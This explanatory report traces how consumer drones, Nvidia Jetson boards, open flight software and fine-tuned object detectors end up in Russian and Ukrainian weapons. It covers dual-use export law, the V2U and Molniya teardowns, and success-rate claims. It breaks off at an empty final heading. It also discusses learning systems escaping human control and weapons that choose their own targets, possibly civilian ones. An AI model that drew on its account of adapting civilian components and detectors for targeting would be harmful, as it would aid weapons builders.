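# How civilian robots and algorithms become weapons, and the risks of machines that keep learning

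## Dual-use technology, autonomy and learning

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Typical examples in the 1970s were jet engines and computers. Today they are small camera drones, cheap computer chips and software that recognises objects in pictures, all of which soldiers in Ukraine rely on. Machines that go on learning after their makers release them raise a separate worry, because they may come to behave in ways that nobody tested. Engineers, export officials and lawyers mean different things by "dual use" and "autonomous", and "self-learning weapon" can describe several quite different machines.

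### Two senses of dual use

Export control law, which governs what may leave a country, defines dual use narrowly. US rules apply the term to items that have civil applications as well as military, terrorist or mass-destruction ones. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, compare this definition with a broader one from the life sciences, which covers findings made for the public good that could also threaten public health or security. The philosopher John Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, describes the general idea behind the broad sense as a technology with a primary purpose that is good, or at least not bad, and a bad secondary use that its developers did not intend. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, adopt the broad sense for robots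 because militias, criminals and terrorists can misuse them as readily as armies can.

The broad sense of dual use is a problem because it covers nearly everything. Grinbaum and Adomaitis give the example of kitchen knives, which are used in at least half of knife crimes but which nobody wants to regulate as dual-use goods. They propose requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. For Forge, an item is dual use if there is a high enough risk that someone will design or produce a weapon with it, or a serious enough threat that someone will build it into an improvised one. On this view, an item's status can change with its circumstances. Scissors are dual use between the airport security screen and the baggage hall, but not in the kitchen. An unmodified hobby drone could likewise become dual use because armed groups had learned to fly it.

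The US Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, used the term "dual-use technology" in its 1979 report *Technology and East-West Trade*. Righetti and Boulanin credit the same agency with coining the term in the 1990s, which is too late. The report's chapter *Multilateral Export Control Policy* names jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers as dual-use items. It also describes CoCom, an informal committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls against communist countries from 1950. CoCom kept one list for munitions, one for atomic energy and one for industrial goods. Members seldom argued over the first two lists, but they did argue over the industrial list because it covered nominally civilian goods with military potential. The term may be older still, since MIT's *Dual-Use Readiness Model* traces it to nuclear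 materials after the Second World War.

Reppy points out in *Managing Dual-Use Technology in an Age of Uncertainty* that during the Cold War the concept of dual use supported both export controls meant to keep advanced technology from hostile states and purchasing policies meant to bring more civilian technology into the US military. A government can therefore try to stop a transfer abroad while speeding up the same kind of transfer at home. The term was later also applied to technology that can be used for good or harm. One of the letters in Issues in Science and Technology's *Limits of Dual Use* dates this sense to 2001, when Australian researchers inadvertently made a pox virus that killed every animal it infected. Investors have since begun to call a company "dual-use" if its products could also meet a government's needs.

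### How civilian technology reaches weapons

Leakage is the movement of civilian technology into weapons, whether by sale, licence, diversion, copying or reuse of open material. These routes have little in common, so a measure that blocks one may not affect another.

The most straightforward route from civilian use to war is lawful sale, in which a soldier or a ministry buys a product on the open market. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists the DJI Mavic, a Chinese-made consumer drone, among the most common drones on the Ukrainian battlefield. The Ukrainian forces who fly it have no direct influence over its development. Controlled goods can also be sold lawfully with official permission. In 1978, CoCom approved 1,035 exceptions to its own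 embargo list, about half of them at the request of the United States, the member with the strictest reputation.

Diversion occurs when someone buys goods in an apparently lawful sale, for an approved user and purpose, and the goods are then passed on in breach of sanctions or the buyer's signed guarantee. Officials have never had a reliable way to foresee this. *Technology and East-West Trade* assesses the military risk of a single sale by considering the recipient's intentions, technical level and past purchases, along with the deterrents to diversion, but concedes that much of this is informed guesswork. It judges that neither end-use guarantees nor monitoring could remove the risk, and describes the goods in question as "virtually all high technology".

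Engineers need only one shipment of a product to take it apart and build their own. In the 1970s, US officials preparing proposals for the CoCom export-control lists already considered, for each item, whether a buyer could extract the technology from the product. CSIS found that in Ukraine an adversary can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encrypting the onboard software slows copying considerably. Those drones are military designs, but civilian drones are no better protected against being taken apart.

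Weapons makers can also use published code, designs and papers that anyone may download. The Robot Operating System, an open collection of robot software with civilian origins, now has a military branch, and Ukrainian manufacturers use Betaflight, an open flight-control program, in drones that crash into their targets. Downloading involves no sale, and no shipment that customs officers could inspect. Forge distinguishes between objects, whose supply the authorities may stop tomorrow even if they fail today, and knowledge of how to make a weapon, which can't be withdrawn once it is out. Open code is more like knowledge in this respect.

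None of this makes leakage wrong in itself. Righetti and Boulanin state that military use does not have to be misuse, and the Issues in Science and Technology letter gives the clear example of a drug for post-traumatic stress, which is beneficial whether or not the patient is a soldier. An invaded country that arms hobby drones is a harder case, though most people would hesitate to call it abuse. Forge, however, counts all weapons innovation as a bad use, including national defence by friendly states, and admits that he assumes this without arguing for it. This disagreement is about the ethics of weapons, and how the technology spreads does not depend on which side is right.

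### Autonomy as a property of functions

*Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), treats autonomy as a property of particular functions, though people often describe a whole robot as autonomous. One machine may perform some functions alone and others only under human control. Each autonomous function works in the same way. Sensors collect data, software interprets them, a control system chooses an action, and motors or other devices carry it out.

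Three functions of a weapon should be considered separately: navigation, which gets the machine to a place; recognition, which finds and labels objects in sensor data; and engagement, which is the use of force against one of those objects. Civilian industry has its own reasons to automate the first two, since a crop-survey drone must hold its course and a factory camera must tell a good part from a faulty one. SIPRI regards autonomous navigation as comparatively harmless and is more concerned about autonomous targeting. If a drone flies itself to a grid square and waits for a person to choose the target, its navigation is autonomous, but the more worrying function, targeting, remains under human control.

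The US definition of an autonomous weapon system is, in substance, a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a similar test, autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Britain's 2017 definition was much stricter, requiring the system to understand higher-level intent and decide on a course of action from it. A drone that found and attacked vehicles of a listed type with nobody watching would meet the US definition but could well fail the British one. When a government denies having autonomous weapons and a campaign group insists that they exist, both may be correct by their own definitions.

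Everyday usage is looser still. Ukraine has no legal definition of autonomy, and its military often uses "autonomous" for anything unmanned. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. It was the first operation of its kind, but people controlled the machines remotely throughout. CSIS concluded that full autonomy had not reached the battlefield and that humans still made the engagement decisions. Its figures stop around the end of 2024, so this conclusion may no longer hold.

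### How a model learns, and when it stops

Most current recognition software is built with machine learning. A machine-learning model is a mathematical procedure that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training.

To build a program that spots tractors in aerial photographs, a company first has people label thousands of pictures. The untrained model guesses what one picture shows, more or less at random. The training software measures how far the guess is from the label and shifts each parameter a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with picture after picture, perhaps millions of times. No programmer writes down what a tractor looks like. In reinforcement learning, another training method, the machine receives a numerical reward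 for good results instead of being shown correct answers.

Models trained this way are opaque. Engineers can observe a model's inputs and outputs, but they struggle to establish what it has learned, and so to predict how it will respond to inputs unlike its training data. Models also make mistakes that people would not. SIPRI cites an experiment in which researchers altered a picture of a lion so slightly that no person could see the change, and the software labelled it a library.

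In offline learning, a system learns only during development. For example, a company trains an image recogniser on a database of tagged pictures, fixes the parameters and ships the product. Engineers call the result a frozen model, and it will always treat the same picture the same way unless someone installs a new version. In online learning, the parameters keep changing in use. A familiar civilian example is a speech recogniser that improves after hearing several samples of its owner's voice. Two copies of that program may be identical when sold but measurably different a month later. These changes are convenient for the owners but make the product harder to certify.

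Frequent updates and unpredictable behavior can both be mistaken for online learning. Ukrainian firms train small recognition models on small sets of images and retrain them as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys. As CSIS describes the process, people collect the data and companies retrain the models, which doesn't require a drone to learn in flight. A machine can also be unpredictable because its program chooses at random between permitted actions, as a robot vacuum cleaner may do when it turns left or right at a chair leg. Such a machine can respond differently to the same situation twice in a row without having learned anything.

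### Two claims, and three meanings of "independent development"

The first claim at issue is that navigation, recognition and control systems built for farms, factories, hobbyists or hospitals end up in weapons, where they guide the use of force. Individual cases can support this claim if someone can trace the component or the code. It is harder to establish how much of the finished weapon came from civilian technology and how much military engineers had to add.

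The second claim, that learning systems in a field with few restrictions could develop beyond human control, is more speculative. Loss of control here means that people can no longer predict, correct or stop what a system does. People can lose one of these abilities and keep the others. A programmer who writes a strong chess program cannot predict its moves but can still switch it off, so evidence that a system is unpredictable does not show that nobody can stop it. The phrase "few restrictions" also needs qualifying, because export law already covers some robotics research, and states agreed in November 2026 to work on an instrument about autonomous weapons, although its legal status remains unsettled (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

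Much of the confusion around the second claim comes from the idea that the technology might "develop independently", which can mean that a machine changes itself through experience. This is called online learning. SIPRI warns that if the learning algorithm is not frozen before deployment, the system might learn something its makers did not intend or do something people do not want. Developers can address this risk by freezing the model before deployment.

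Independent development can also mean that many developers advance the field without oversight, even if the machines themselves stay the same. Righetti and Boulanin note that the preprint servers for biology and medicine screen submissions for biosecurity risks, while robotics has no comparable check and no regulation of its own. They add that a nuclear or biological weapon takes the resources of a state or something close to it, whereas a motivated individual can assemble a crude mobile weapon from open designs and shop-bought parts. However, they also note that untested and poorly documented code is hard to reuse even for experts, and that a theoretical paper is a long way from a working package. Still, no single person or company could halt this kind of development, because none runs it.

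The remaining possibility is that AI systems build other AI systems by writing the code, choosing the training data or running the experiments that produce a successor model. It then matters how much of the process people still understand and approve at each step. A rule against online learning would not prevent AI systems from building successors this way, because every model could be frozen on release.

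## Commercial drones, computer boards and open flight software in weapons

The best evidence that civilian technology ends up in weapons comes from wreckage. Ukraine's military intelligence service takes apart Russian drones and missiles and publishes photographs of the insides in an online catalogue. The catalogue, War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*, listed 6,377 components and 214 weapon units on 13 November 2026. Ukraine is fighting Russia and wants tighter sanctions, so its statements about what a part did inside a weapon need checking, but its identifications of the parts are more dependable. The lawyer Jackson (2026) reports in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* that Nvidia, the American chip company, confirmed from photographs that the modules in one group of recovered drones were its own.

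### The layers of a converted drone

A small attack drone has an airframe, a flight controller, sensors and usually a communications link. Some drones also carry a separate computer. Different civilian industries made each of these parts cheap, but the military user has to do much more work on some parts than on others.

The airframe is the body of the drone, with its motors and propellers. Aerial photography and hobby racing created a mass market for small quadcopters, and Righetti and Boulanin add that 3D printing has made robots cheaper to produce and modify. Ukrainian forces mostly fly first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer by watching video from an onboard camera. In 2022 they favoured a small type that was easy to get and assemble, but they later moved to larger craft that fly farther and lift more.

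CSIS found that one such quadcopter can do several jobs, depending on what soldiers attach to it. An explosive charge makes it a one-way attack drone, a release mechanism makes it a bomber, extra sensors make it a scout, and signal equipment makes it a relay that passes radio traffic between a pilot and other drones. A customs officer inspecting a crate of bare quadcopters therefore could not tell whether they were meant for bombing or filming.

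Larger civilian drones pose the same problem. Texas A&M University's *Weaponized commercial drones are creating new challenges for national security efforts* (2026) quotes Dan DeBree, who teaches at the university's school of government, on the "democratization of air power". DeBree notes that farmers can buy crop drones that fly 100 miles with a heavy load, and that nothing stops a lone attacker from buying one too. He says the technology is already spreading quickly to drug cartels.

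The flight controller is a small circuit board that keeps the aircraft steady. It reads motion sensors many times a second and corrects the motors faster than any pilot could. Weapons makers, like hobbyists, seem to buy these boards by brand. In *Ukraine's intelligence again names Chinese SpeedyBee parts in Russia's Molniya drones*, Vivdych (2026) reports that investigators catalogued the same SpeedyBee controller in two versions of the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, a year apart, so the supply evidently continued. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine (2025) found only Chinese components, including the autopilot, in another Russian drone, a small scout that doubles as a decoy for air defences.

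Hobby pilots have written good flight-controller software for free. Betaflight, which many Ukrainian makers of attack drones use, began as software for flying racing and acrobatic quadcopters. It turns the pilot's stick movements into motor speeds and works the same way whatever the drone carries. It does not recognise targets. Even so, Righetti and Boulanin rate open flight-control software as riskier than an open design for a surgical robot. Someone could use either to hurt a person, but the flight software is easier to misuse directly and can do harm on a larger scale because it lets a machine move around.

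A drone that must recognise objects or find its way without a pilot also needs a computer that can run a trained model on board. Delivery drones and household robots have created a market for these computers. NVIDIA lists Alphabet's drone delivery company, Wing, and the home-cleaning robot maker Matic Robots among the companies adopting its Jetson computers. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that Jetsons are small and cheap for their computing power, which suits a cramped airframe. The military user has to add a model trained on military targets and link it to the steering. Ukrainian firms sell this as a finished module, usually smaller than a bar of soap, that fits several types of drone and even gun turrets. Most drones still had no such module in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year and built nearly 2 million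 drones in all.

Cameras are cheap because phones, security systems and video production all need them. Ukrinform's *Ukraine's defense intelligence reveals components used in Russia's Knyaz Veshchy Oleg* describes a Russian reconnaissance drone whose forward-facing camera is a networked model from a security company in Shenzhen. Other sensors have no such consumer market. Russia has started to fit some of its Geran-2 drones, its version of the Iranian Shahed-136, with a seeker that detects emissions from Ukrainian radars and air-defence systems. Investigators found foreign electronics in that seeker too, although the seeker itself had to be designed for military use.

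Drone users have borrowed hobby radio, mobile phone networks and, more recently, the telecommunications industry's optical fibre for communications. A drone that trails a fibre sends out no radio signal, so an enemy can't jam the link and has trouble detecting the aircraft. One drawback, according to DeBree, is that the fibre, which can stretch for 15 kilometres, leads back to the launch site. For Nordsint's *Gone fishing* (2026), investigators posing as buyers received an invoice from a Chinese retailer for 15,000 kilometres of fibre at just under $30 a kilometre. The order would cost about $450,000 and be enough for a thousand flights of 15 kilometres each.

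A drone can also operate without a communications link. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that Molniya drones recovered in the city of Zaporizhzhia had Nvidia computers and no radio antennas. The onboard computer replaced both the communications layer and the pilot.

### Islamic State and the Robot Operating System

Armed groups with no arms industry began using commercial drones early. Righetti and Boulanin report that groups such as Islamic State have used them in the Middle East for almost a decade, together with an open ground-control program that they call QGround. Ground-control software runs on a laptop or tablet and lets the user plan a route on a map, send it to the aircraft and follow the flight on the screen, for example to survey a field or inspect a power line.

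According to Righetti and Boulanin, the armed groups also used these tools to counter no-fly zones. Some manufacturers program their drones or apps to refuse flights in restricted areas, such as around airports. These restrictions affect only people who keep using the manufacturer's software. The two researchers mention the case briefly and do not measure how much the open program added to what the drones could already do. The drones themselves probably contributed more, since a pilot can fly one by hand without planning a route.

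The Robot Operating System (ROS) entered military work by a more official path. Despite its name, it is a collection of tools rather than an operating system like Windows, and it lets the separate programs in a robot exchange messages in a common format. For example, one program publishes camera images, another builds a map from them, and a third uses the map to plan a path. A laboratory can replace the mapping program, even with one written for a different robot, without rewriting the other two. Engineers of military vehicles also want this convenience, and a version called ROS-M now supports their work.

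Righetti and Boulanin note that most users of ROS and its industrial version acknowledge that they invest too little in cybersecurity. That may be tolerable in a warehouse, but not in an army, whose opponent will actively try to break into the robot. Military developers who adopt ROS don't have to invent a message system, but they must secure and test one that others wrote for peaceful settings.

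### Inside the V2U

The V2U is a Russian loitering munition, a drone that looks for a target and destroys itself in the attack. It is the most thoroughly documented self-guiding weapon built largely from commercial parts. Ukrainian intelligence says it first appeared at a public event in the Russian city of Kazan in September 2024, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition*. Its first known combat use was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025. By mid-May the Ukrainian radio expert Serhii Beskrestnov, who had inspected recovered examples, was reporting as many as 30 to 50 a day. Ukrainian intelligence published its findings on 9 June 2025.

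Most of the drone's components were Chinese. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, lists a Chinese motor, satellite-navigation receiver, storage drive, rangefinder and power electronics. The modem had a Russian label but Chinese components. The image sensor came from Sony in Japan and a relay from the Irish company TE Connectivity. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* also lists a Swiss microcontroller and an American wireless adapter. The central computer was a Chinese product built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin, an American module.

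Several of these are ordinary consumer or hobby goods. The motor's manufacturer, Shanghai Dualsky Models, supplies model aircraft. The modem's SIM card came from a Ukrainian mobile operator, so the drone could use the phone network of the country it was attacking. Relays and microcontrollers are industrial parts found in many machines. The warhead, however, was a 2.9-kilogram military munition designed to pierce armour, scatter fragments and start fires.

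Investigators found only one satellite-navigation module, which they took as a sign that Russia was moving away from satellite guidance, which Ukraine jams. They think the drone navigates by comparing live camera images with terrain photographs stored before take-off. A downward-facing laser sensor may help by measuring the shape of the ground. A human pilot can also take over through the phone network.

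Reports differ on the V2U's range. Militarnyi gives a cruising speed of 60 kilometres an hour and a flight time of up to one hour, which implies a maximum range of 60 kilometres. Beskrestnov has given two estimates, 40 to 60 kilometres and 80 kilometres. A petrol-driven variant reportedly flies farther.

Ukrainian intelligence states that the V2U can search for and select targets by itself, but there is little evidence of how well it does so. In May 2025, Beskrestnov reported that seven of them struck the village of Velykyi Burluk after circling in formation, apparently having spotted vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. Each drone had coloured wings, which he believed helped the others to recognise it. According to Long War Journal, if the drones did choose these targets themselves, their software may be unable to distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones, or its makers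 may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides use them. Taking the hardware apart cannot show which explanation is right. Ukrainian intelligence did not say whether the drones actually coordinate with each other.

### The Nvidia module in other weapons

Later in June 2025, investigators found a related Nvidia board in a Shahed with the serial number MS001. War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025) identifies it as a "Developer Kit", the packaged version that Nvidia sells for learning and prototyping. The Ukrainian general Vladyslav Klochkov called the drone "a digital predator" that picks out the most valuable target and adapts to changes. Military intelligence was more cautious, telling Litnarovych in *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* that the computer was believed to allow target recognition and guidance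 in the final approach. It had not confirmed that the drone could change its route in response to air defences.

The third case is a cruise missile, the S-71M Monochrome. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine announced in August 2026 that it had found a Jetson Orin in the missile, but wrote only that this "may indicate" the use of AI (*Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile*, 2026). Reports the same month described the module in the Molniya drone, whose computer was not encrypted. Investigators read its stored terrain images and the code that identified objects to attack, and concluded that a Molniya had chosen its own target in a fatal strike on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. DroneXL remarks that a chip on a board proves only that the hardware was there, so the readable software makes the Molniya case stronger than the others.

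Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) covers all four of these weapons. Jackson's search of the Ukrainian catalogue found nine records for Nvidia parts, some of them in other systems such as the Lancet, an earlier loitering munition. He warns that this is not a count of weapons, since one record can represent a part used throughout a production run. The German company Quantum Systems also puts Jetson Orin computers in the Vector scout drones it supplies to Ukraine.

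How the modules get to Russia is only partly known. Nvidia stopped selling there directly in March 2022. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* points out that the type of module in the Monochrome did not go on sale until a year later, so it can't have been old Russian stock. Dovhaniuk reports in *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile* that the catalogue dates its manufacture to March 2025. Between then and the Ukrainian announcement, at most about seventeen months later, the module changed hands, was built into a missile and came down in Ukraine.

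Trade records suggest that many of Russia's drone components come from or through China and Hong Kong. Jackson cites a Reuters report, based on customs data from the security nonprofit C4ADS, that about $17.6 million of Nvidia goods entered Russia through Hong Kong firms between August and December 2023. They included an older Jetson model of the kind that Ukraine had already found in drones. The figure covers all types of Nvidia goods, and it does not show that Nvidia approved the shipments or that all of them were illegal. More broadly, the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE 2023) calculated that China had supplied 67 per cent of Russia's critical drone components since the full-scale invasion, with 17 per cent passing through Hong Kong.

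Modules can also reach weapons makers inside other products, as with the V2U's Chinese minicomputer. The company that designed the chip may then be two or three sales away from the weapons maker. Ukrainian intelligence named two Russian and two Chinese companies that it believes helped supply and assemble the V2U's components. Jackson treats this claim as a lead for investigators because no court has tested it.

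Nvidia has responded to these reports twice. In 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, it said the modules were consumer-grade products for students, developers and startups, were not available in Russia and were not designed for military purposes. It promised to cut off any distributor it found breaking US export controls. In August 2026, after the Monochrome finding, it repeated most of this but added that many resellers offered used Jetsons and that "we cannot track products after they are sold". In the full statement, printed in HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*, it also promised "appropriate action" against customers who break the rules.

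The wreckage is consistent with Nvidia's account, since a company can refuse to sell to Russia and still have its boards arrive there through a chain of resellers. But Nvidia in effect admits in the second statement that the remedy in the first is weak, because cutting off a distributor does nothing about boards already sold.

### Armed ground robots and robot dogs

Ground robots have entered battle more slowly than drones. Police forces used remote-controlled vehicles to inspect suspected bombs long before the war in Ukraine, and the military versions work in much the same way, with a person steering from a distance. Armies mainly add a payload, which may be supplies, mines or a machine gun, and protection for the radio link.

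The use of ground robots in combat is well established. In the assault near Lyptsi in December 2024, some of the Ukrainian ground vehicles fired machine guns at Russian positions, while others cleared mines. The machines that survived drove back behind Ukrainian lines. Ukraine approved 33 types of ground robot in the first nine months of 2024, out of a little more than 40 approved since the invasion. In July 2025, Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade reported that it had taken Russian soldiers prisoner using only drones and ground robots.

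None of this required the vehicles to drive themselves. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had hardly begun to explore autonomous navigation on the ground, which is technically and environmentally harder than in the air. A drone at altitude meets few obstacles, while mud, craters, rubble or wire can end a ground vehicle's mission. The vehicles' guns may therefore become more autonomous than their navigation, since the recognition modules that Ukrainian firms build for drones also work on turrets.

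The civilian buyers of legged robots are mainly laboratories and companies that want to inspect industrial sites with stairs and narrow passages. Armed versions have appeared mostly at trade fairs and exercises. In October 2021 the American company Ghost Robotics showed a four-legged robot with a rifle on its back at an army convention in Washington, and in May 2024 Chinese soldiers brought a rifle-carrying robot dog to a joint exercise with Cambodia. Such displays prove that a legged robot can carry a gun, but they give little evidence of whether it can aim after walking over broken ground, how long its battery lasts under load or what happens when an enemy jams its radio. As of late 2026, a well-documented case of an armed legged robot firing at an enemy in battle is hard to find. Soldiers have less reason to want one while a flying drone can cover the same ground faster.

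### What still takes skill or scarce supplies

A list of foreign parts can easily give the wrong idea of what a weapon depends on, because lists differ in what they count as a part. Of the 97 foreign components that Ukrainian intelligence recovered from the MS001 Shahed, 65 came from American companies and eight from Chinese ones. That list counts individual chips, such as voltage regulators. Accounts of the V2U suggest the reverse, with more Chinese parts than American, but they mostly name whole assemblies, and a Chinese circuit board may well have American chips on it.

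Many of the parts are also easy to replace. DW counted 137 German components in the Ukrainian catalogue, of which about 50 were transistors. Engineers can usually get an equivalent transistor from another maker, so losing a supplier might mean some redesign and a delay. The MS001's signal processor was an American programmable chip. Earlier versions had used a Chinese chip for the same work, so the American one was clearly not essential, though it may be better or more reliable.

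Ukrainian intelligence argues that Russia still cannot fully replace foreign high-tech components with its own. This is probably true. *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, an earlier study by the Institute for Science and International Security, found that the Lancet relied on imported motors and image-processing parts. But Russia does not have to make a component at home if it can buy a similar one in China. The Jetson appears in at least four weapons, which suggests that Russian designers like it and can get enough of them. It is not known whether another board would work nearly as well. Even if one did, losing the Jetson would be an inconvenience, because moving trained software to a different company's chips takes work.

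A shortage reveals more than a teardown because it shows what happens when a part stops coming. China banned the sale of key drone and electronic components to Ukraine, but Ukrainian companies still made more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024. They adapted partly by producing more at home. The strain on optical fibre supplies has only begun. A Chinese vendor told Nordsint that it had lost five clients in a single month because of rising cable prices. Makers of fibre-guided drones have few alternatives, since an ordinary radio link would expose the drones to the jamming that fibre avoids.

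Autonomous features have made drones easier to fly. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate a drone with these features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas flying by hand took many hours of practice. The harder work now falls to developers. They can download computer-vision software for free, but they also need suitable pictures of military equipment, people to label them and a way to test the result under battlefield conditions. According to Calibre Defence, the V2U's autonomy depends on whether its developers trained the models effectively.

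Trained software is easy to copy if its owners leave it unprotected. The computers in the Molniya drones were unencrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could examine the software, which probably took more work to develop than any other part of the weapon. It ran on boards that students could buy.

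## How recognition software comes to select targets

A drone with a camera and a small computer still needs an object detector to look for targets. This is software that finds and labels things in an image and gives each label a confidence score. The detectors in weapons work the same way as those that count cars at a junction or stop a warehouse robot from running people over. Developers can usually adapt a civilian detector, which takes much less work than building one from scratch.

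### Teaching a detector new objects

A detector takes in a photograph and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "bicycle" and a score between 0 and 1. The user picks a threshold, and the program discards every box that scores lower. A high threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more real objects, so the right choice depends on which mistake is worse.

Developers first train the model on a large collection of labelled everyday pictures, such as COCO, which has more than 200,000 photographs and covers 80 kinds of object, including people, cars, trucks and boats. The model processes each picture in a series of layers. After training, the early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and the middle layers respond to combinations of these, such as a wheel or the texture of fur. Only the last layers turn these combinations into boxes and labels.

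Suppose a beekeepers' association wants to count hives from the air, but "beehive" is not one of the 80 labels. Its programmer adds the label and trains the existing model further on a few hundred aerial photographs in which volunteers have drawn boxes round the hives. Engineers call this fine-tuning.

A few hundred pictures may be enough because most of the parameters already have useful values. The model can already detect edges, shadows and straight sides, so it only has to learn which combination of them makes a hive. Similarly, a person who already knows horses and zebras can recognise an okapi after seeing one picture of it.

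Fine-tuning needs more data when the new pictures look very different from those the model was first trained on. Everyday photographs mostly show things from the side and in daylight, so training on them helps less with thermal images or views from high altitude. A small collection can also teach the model the wrong thing. If every hive in the pictures stands in a meadow, the model may partly learn to find meadows, and nobody will notice until it misses a hive on a roof.

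Retraining an existing computer-vision model to recognize tanks follows the same procedure as retraining it to recognize beehives. Ukrainian firms can train on small sets of images partly because they start from such models. According to CSIS, their small models run on cheap chips and did better on drone footage than one large model meant to cover everything. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that Russian developers work in much the same way, adapting Western and Chinese models whose parameters anyone can download.

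ZN.ua's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні*, a Ukrainian news report, describes systems that learn a category such as "river" or "military truck" from thousands of images that people have labelled. A team in Ukraine's defence ministry, known as Avengers, lacked the staff to label the images and relied on volunteers and private companies.

Fine-tuning also works for sound. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles, got its recognition software from Respeecher, a startup that had made artificial voices for Hollywood. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of it.

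### Recognising, following and choosing

Software recognises a truck when it puts a box round it in a video frame and labels it "truck". Tracking means keeping the box on the same truck from one frame to the next, and a program can do this without identifying the object. Skydio, an American drone maker, developed tracking in 2014 for consumer drones to follow athletes, and later adapted it for military use. Choosing a target means deciding which of the boxed objects, if any, to attack.

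Most Ukrainian systems in the CSIS study left the choice of target to a person. In a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, the pilot chose a moving truck on the video screen and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the software flew the drone the rest of the way. But if jamming cuts the radio link during the final approach, nobody can call the drone off.

*Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons by the Ukrainian research group Molfar Intelligence Institute and the technology outlet AIN, examines how much hardware each function needs. American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already matching camera images to a stored map in the 1980s. The unit that does this in a Russian cruise missile weighs about 20 kilograms. A computer the size of a credit card can now do the same job, and can also follow a target that an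 operator has picked. Finding and classifying possible targets takes a more powerful computer board, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin.

Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that the last step, from a machine that proposes targets to one that attacks them on its own, needs no new hardware or software. If they are right, investigators cannot tell from the computer in a wrecked machine whether a person approved the strike. They need other evidence, such as the radio equipment or the program itself.

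Military writers distinguish three arrangements by how much control a person has over an attack. With a human "in the loop", the machine may find and follow objects, but an operator must approve each attack. With a human "on the loop", the machine can attack by itself, but someone watches and can intervene. With a human "out of the loop", the machine attacks by itself and nobody can intervene. The boundaries are less clear in practice. The Molfar study cites research by SIPRI on automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion over one's own judgement. The faster the suggestions arrive, the less time an operator has to check each one. If the operator approves every suggestion, the software is in effect choosing the targets, even though a human is formally in the loop.

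### What the Ukrainian success rates measure

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. These figures mainly reflect last-mile guidance rather than target selection. A pilot confirms the target, and the software then flies the final approach.

Pilots often lose a drone at this stage for reasons unrelated to recognising the target. Their signal can lag by two or three seconds, during which a vehicle at 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres. Portable jammers also cut the radio link within roughly 200 to 300 metres of the target they protect. Software on the drone avoids both problems if it can lock on from far enough away. According to CSIS, recognition ranges have grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. The earlier range of 300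 metres left a drone barely any margin before the jamming began.

The figures come from CSIS interviews with dozens of Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Several people from different organisations agreed on the success rates. The interviewees know the battlefield well, but some of them sell these systems. CSIS describes no trial in which comparable pilots attacked comparable targets with and without the software.

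CSIS describes the improvement as "three to four times", but an increase from 20 to 70 per cent is a factor of 3.5, and one from 10 to 80 per cent is a factor of eight. The improvement also depends on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told CSIS that small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed on 10 to 15 per cent of missions, while highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. A skilled pilot's success rate might therefore only double.

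CSIS also reports that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. This fits the percentages, since a success rate of about 12 per cent means roughly eight drones per hit, and 75 per cent means between one and two. But both sets of figures probably come from the same people, so their agreement adds little evidence.

A strike counts as successful if the drone lands within what operators call a reasonable radius of the target. The 70–80 per cent success rate therefore doesn't measure how often the software mistakes one object for another, or how many bystanders a strike injures. A drone that picks its own target relies on its detector to identify it, which a pilot would otherwise have done. The recognition ranges don't measure the detector's accuracy either, because software can lock on to the wrong thing from 2 kilometres away.

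### The Zaporizhzhia strike

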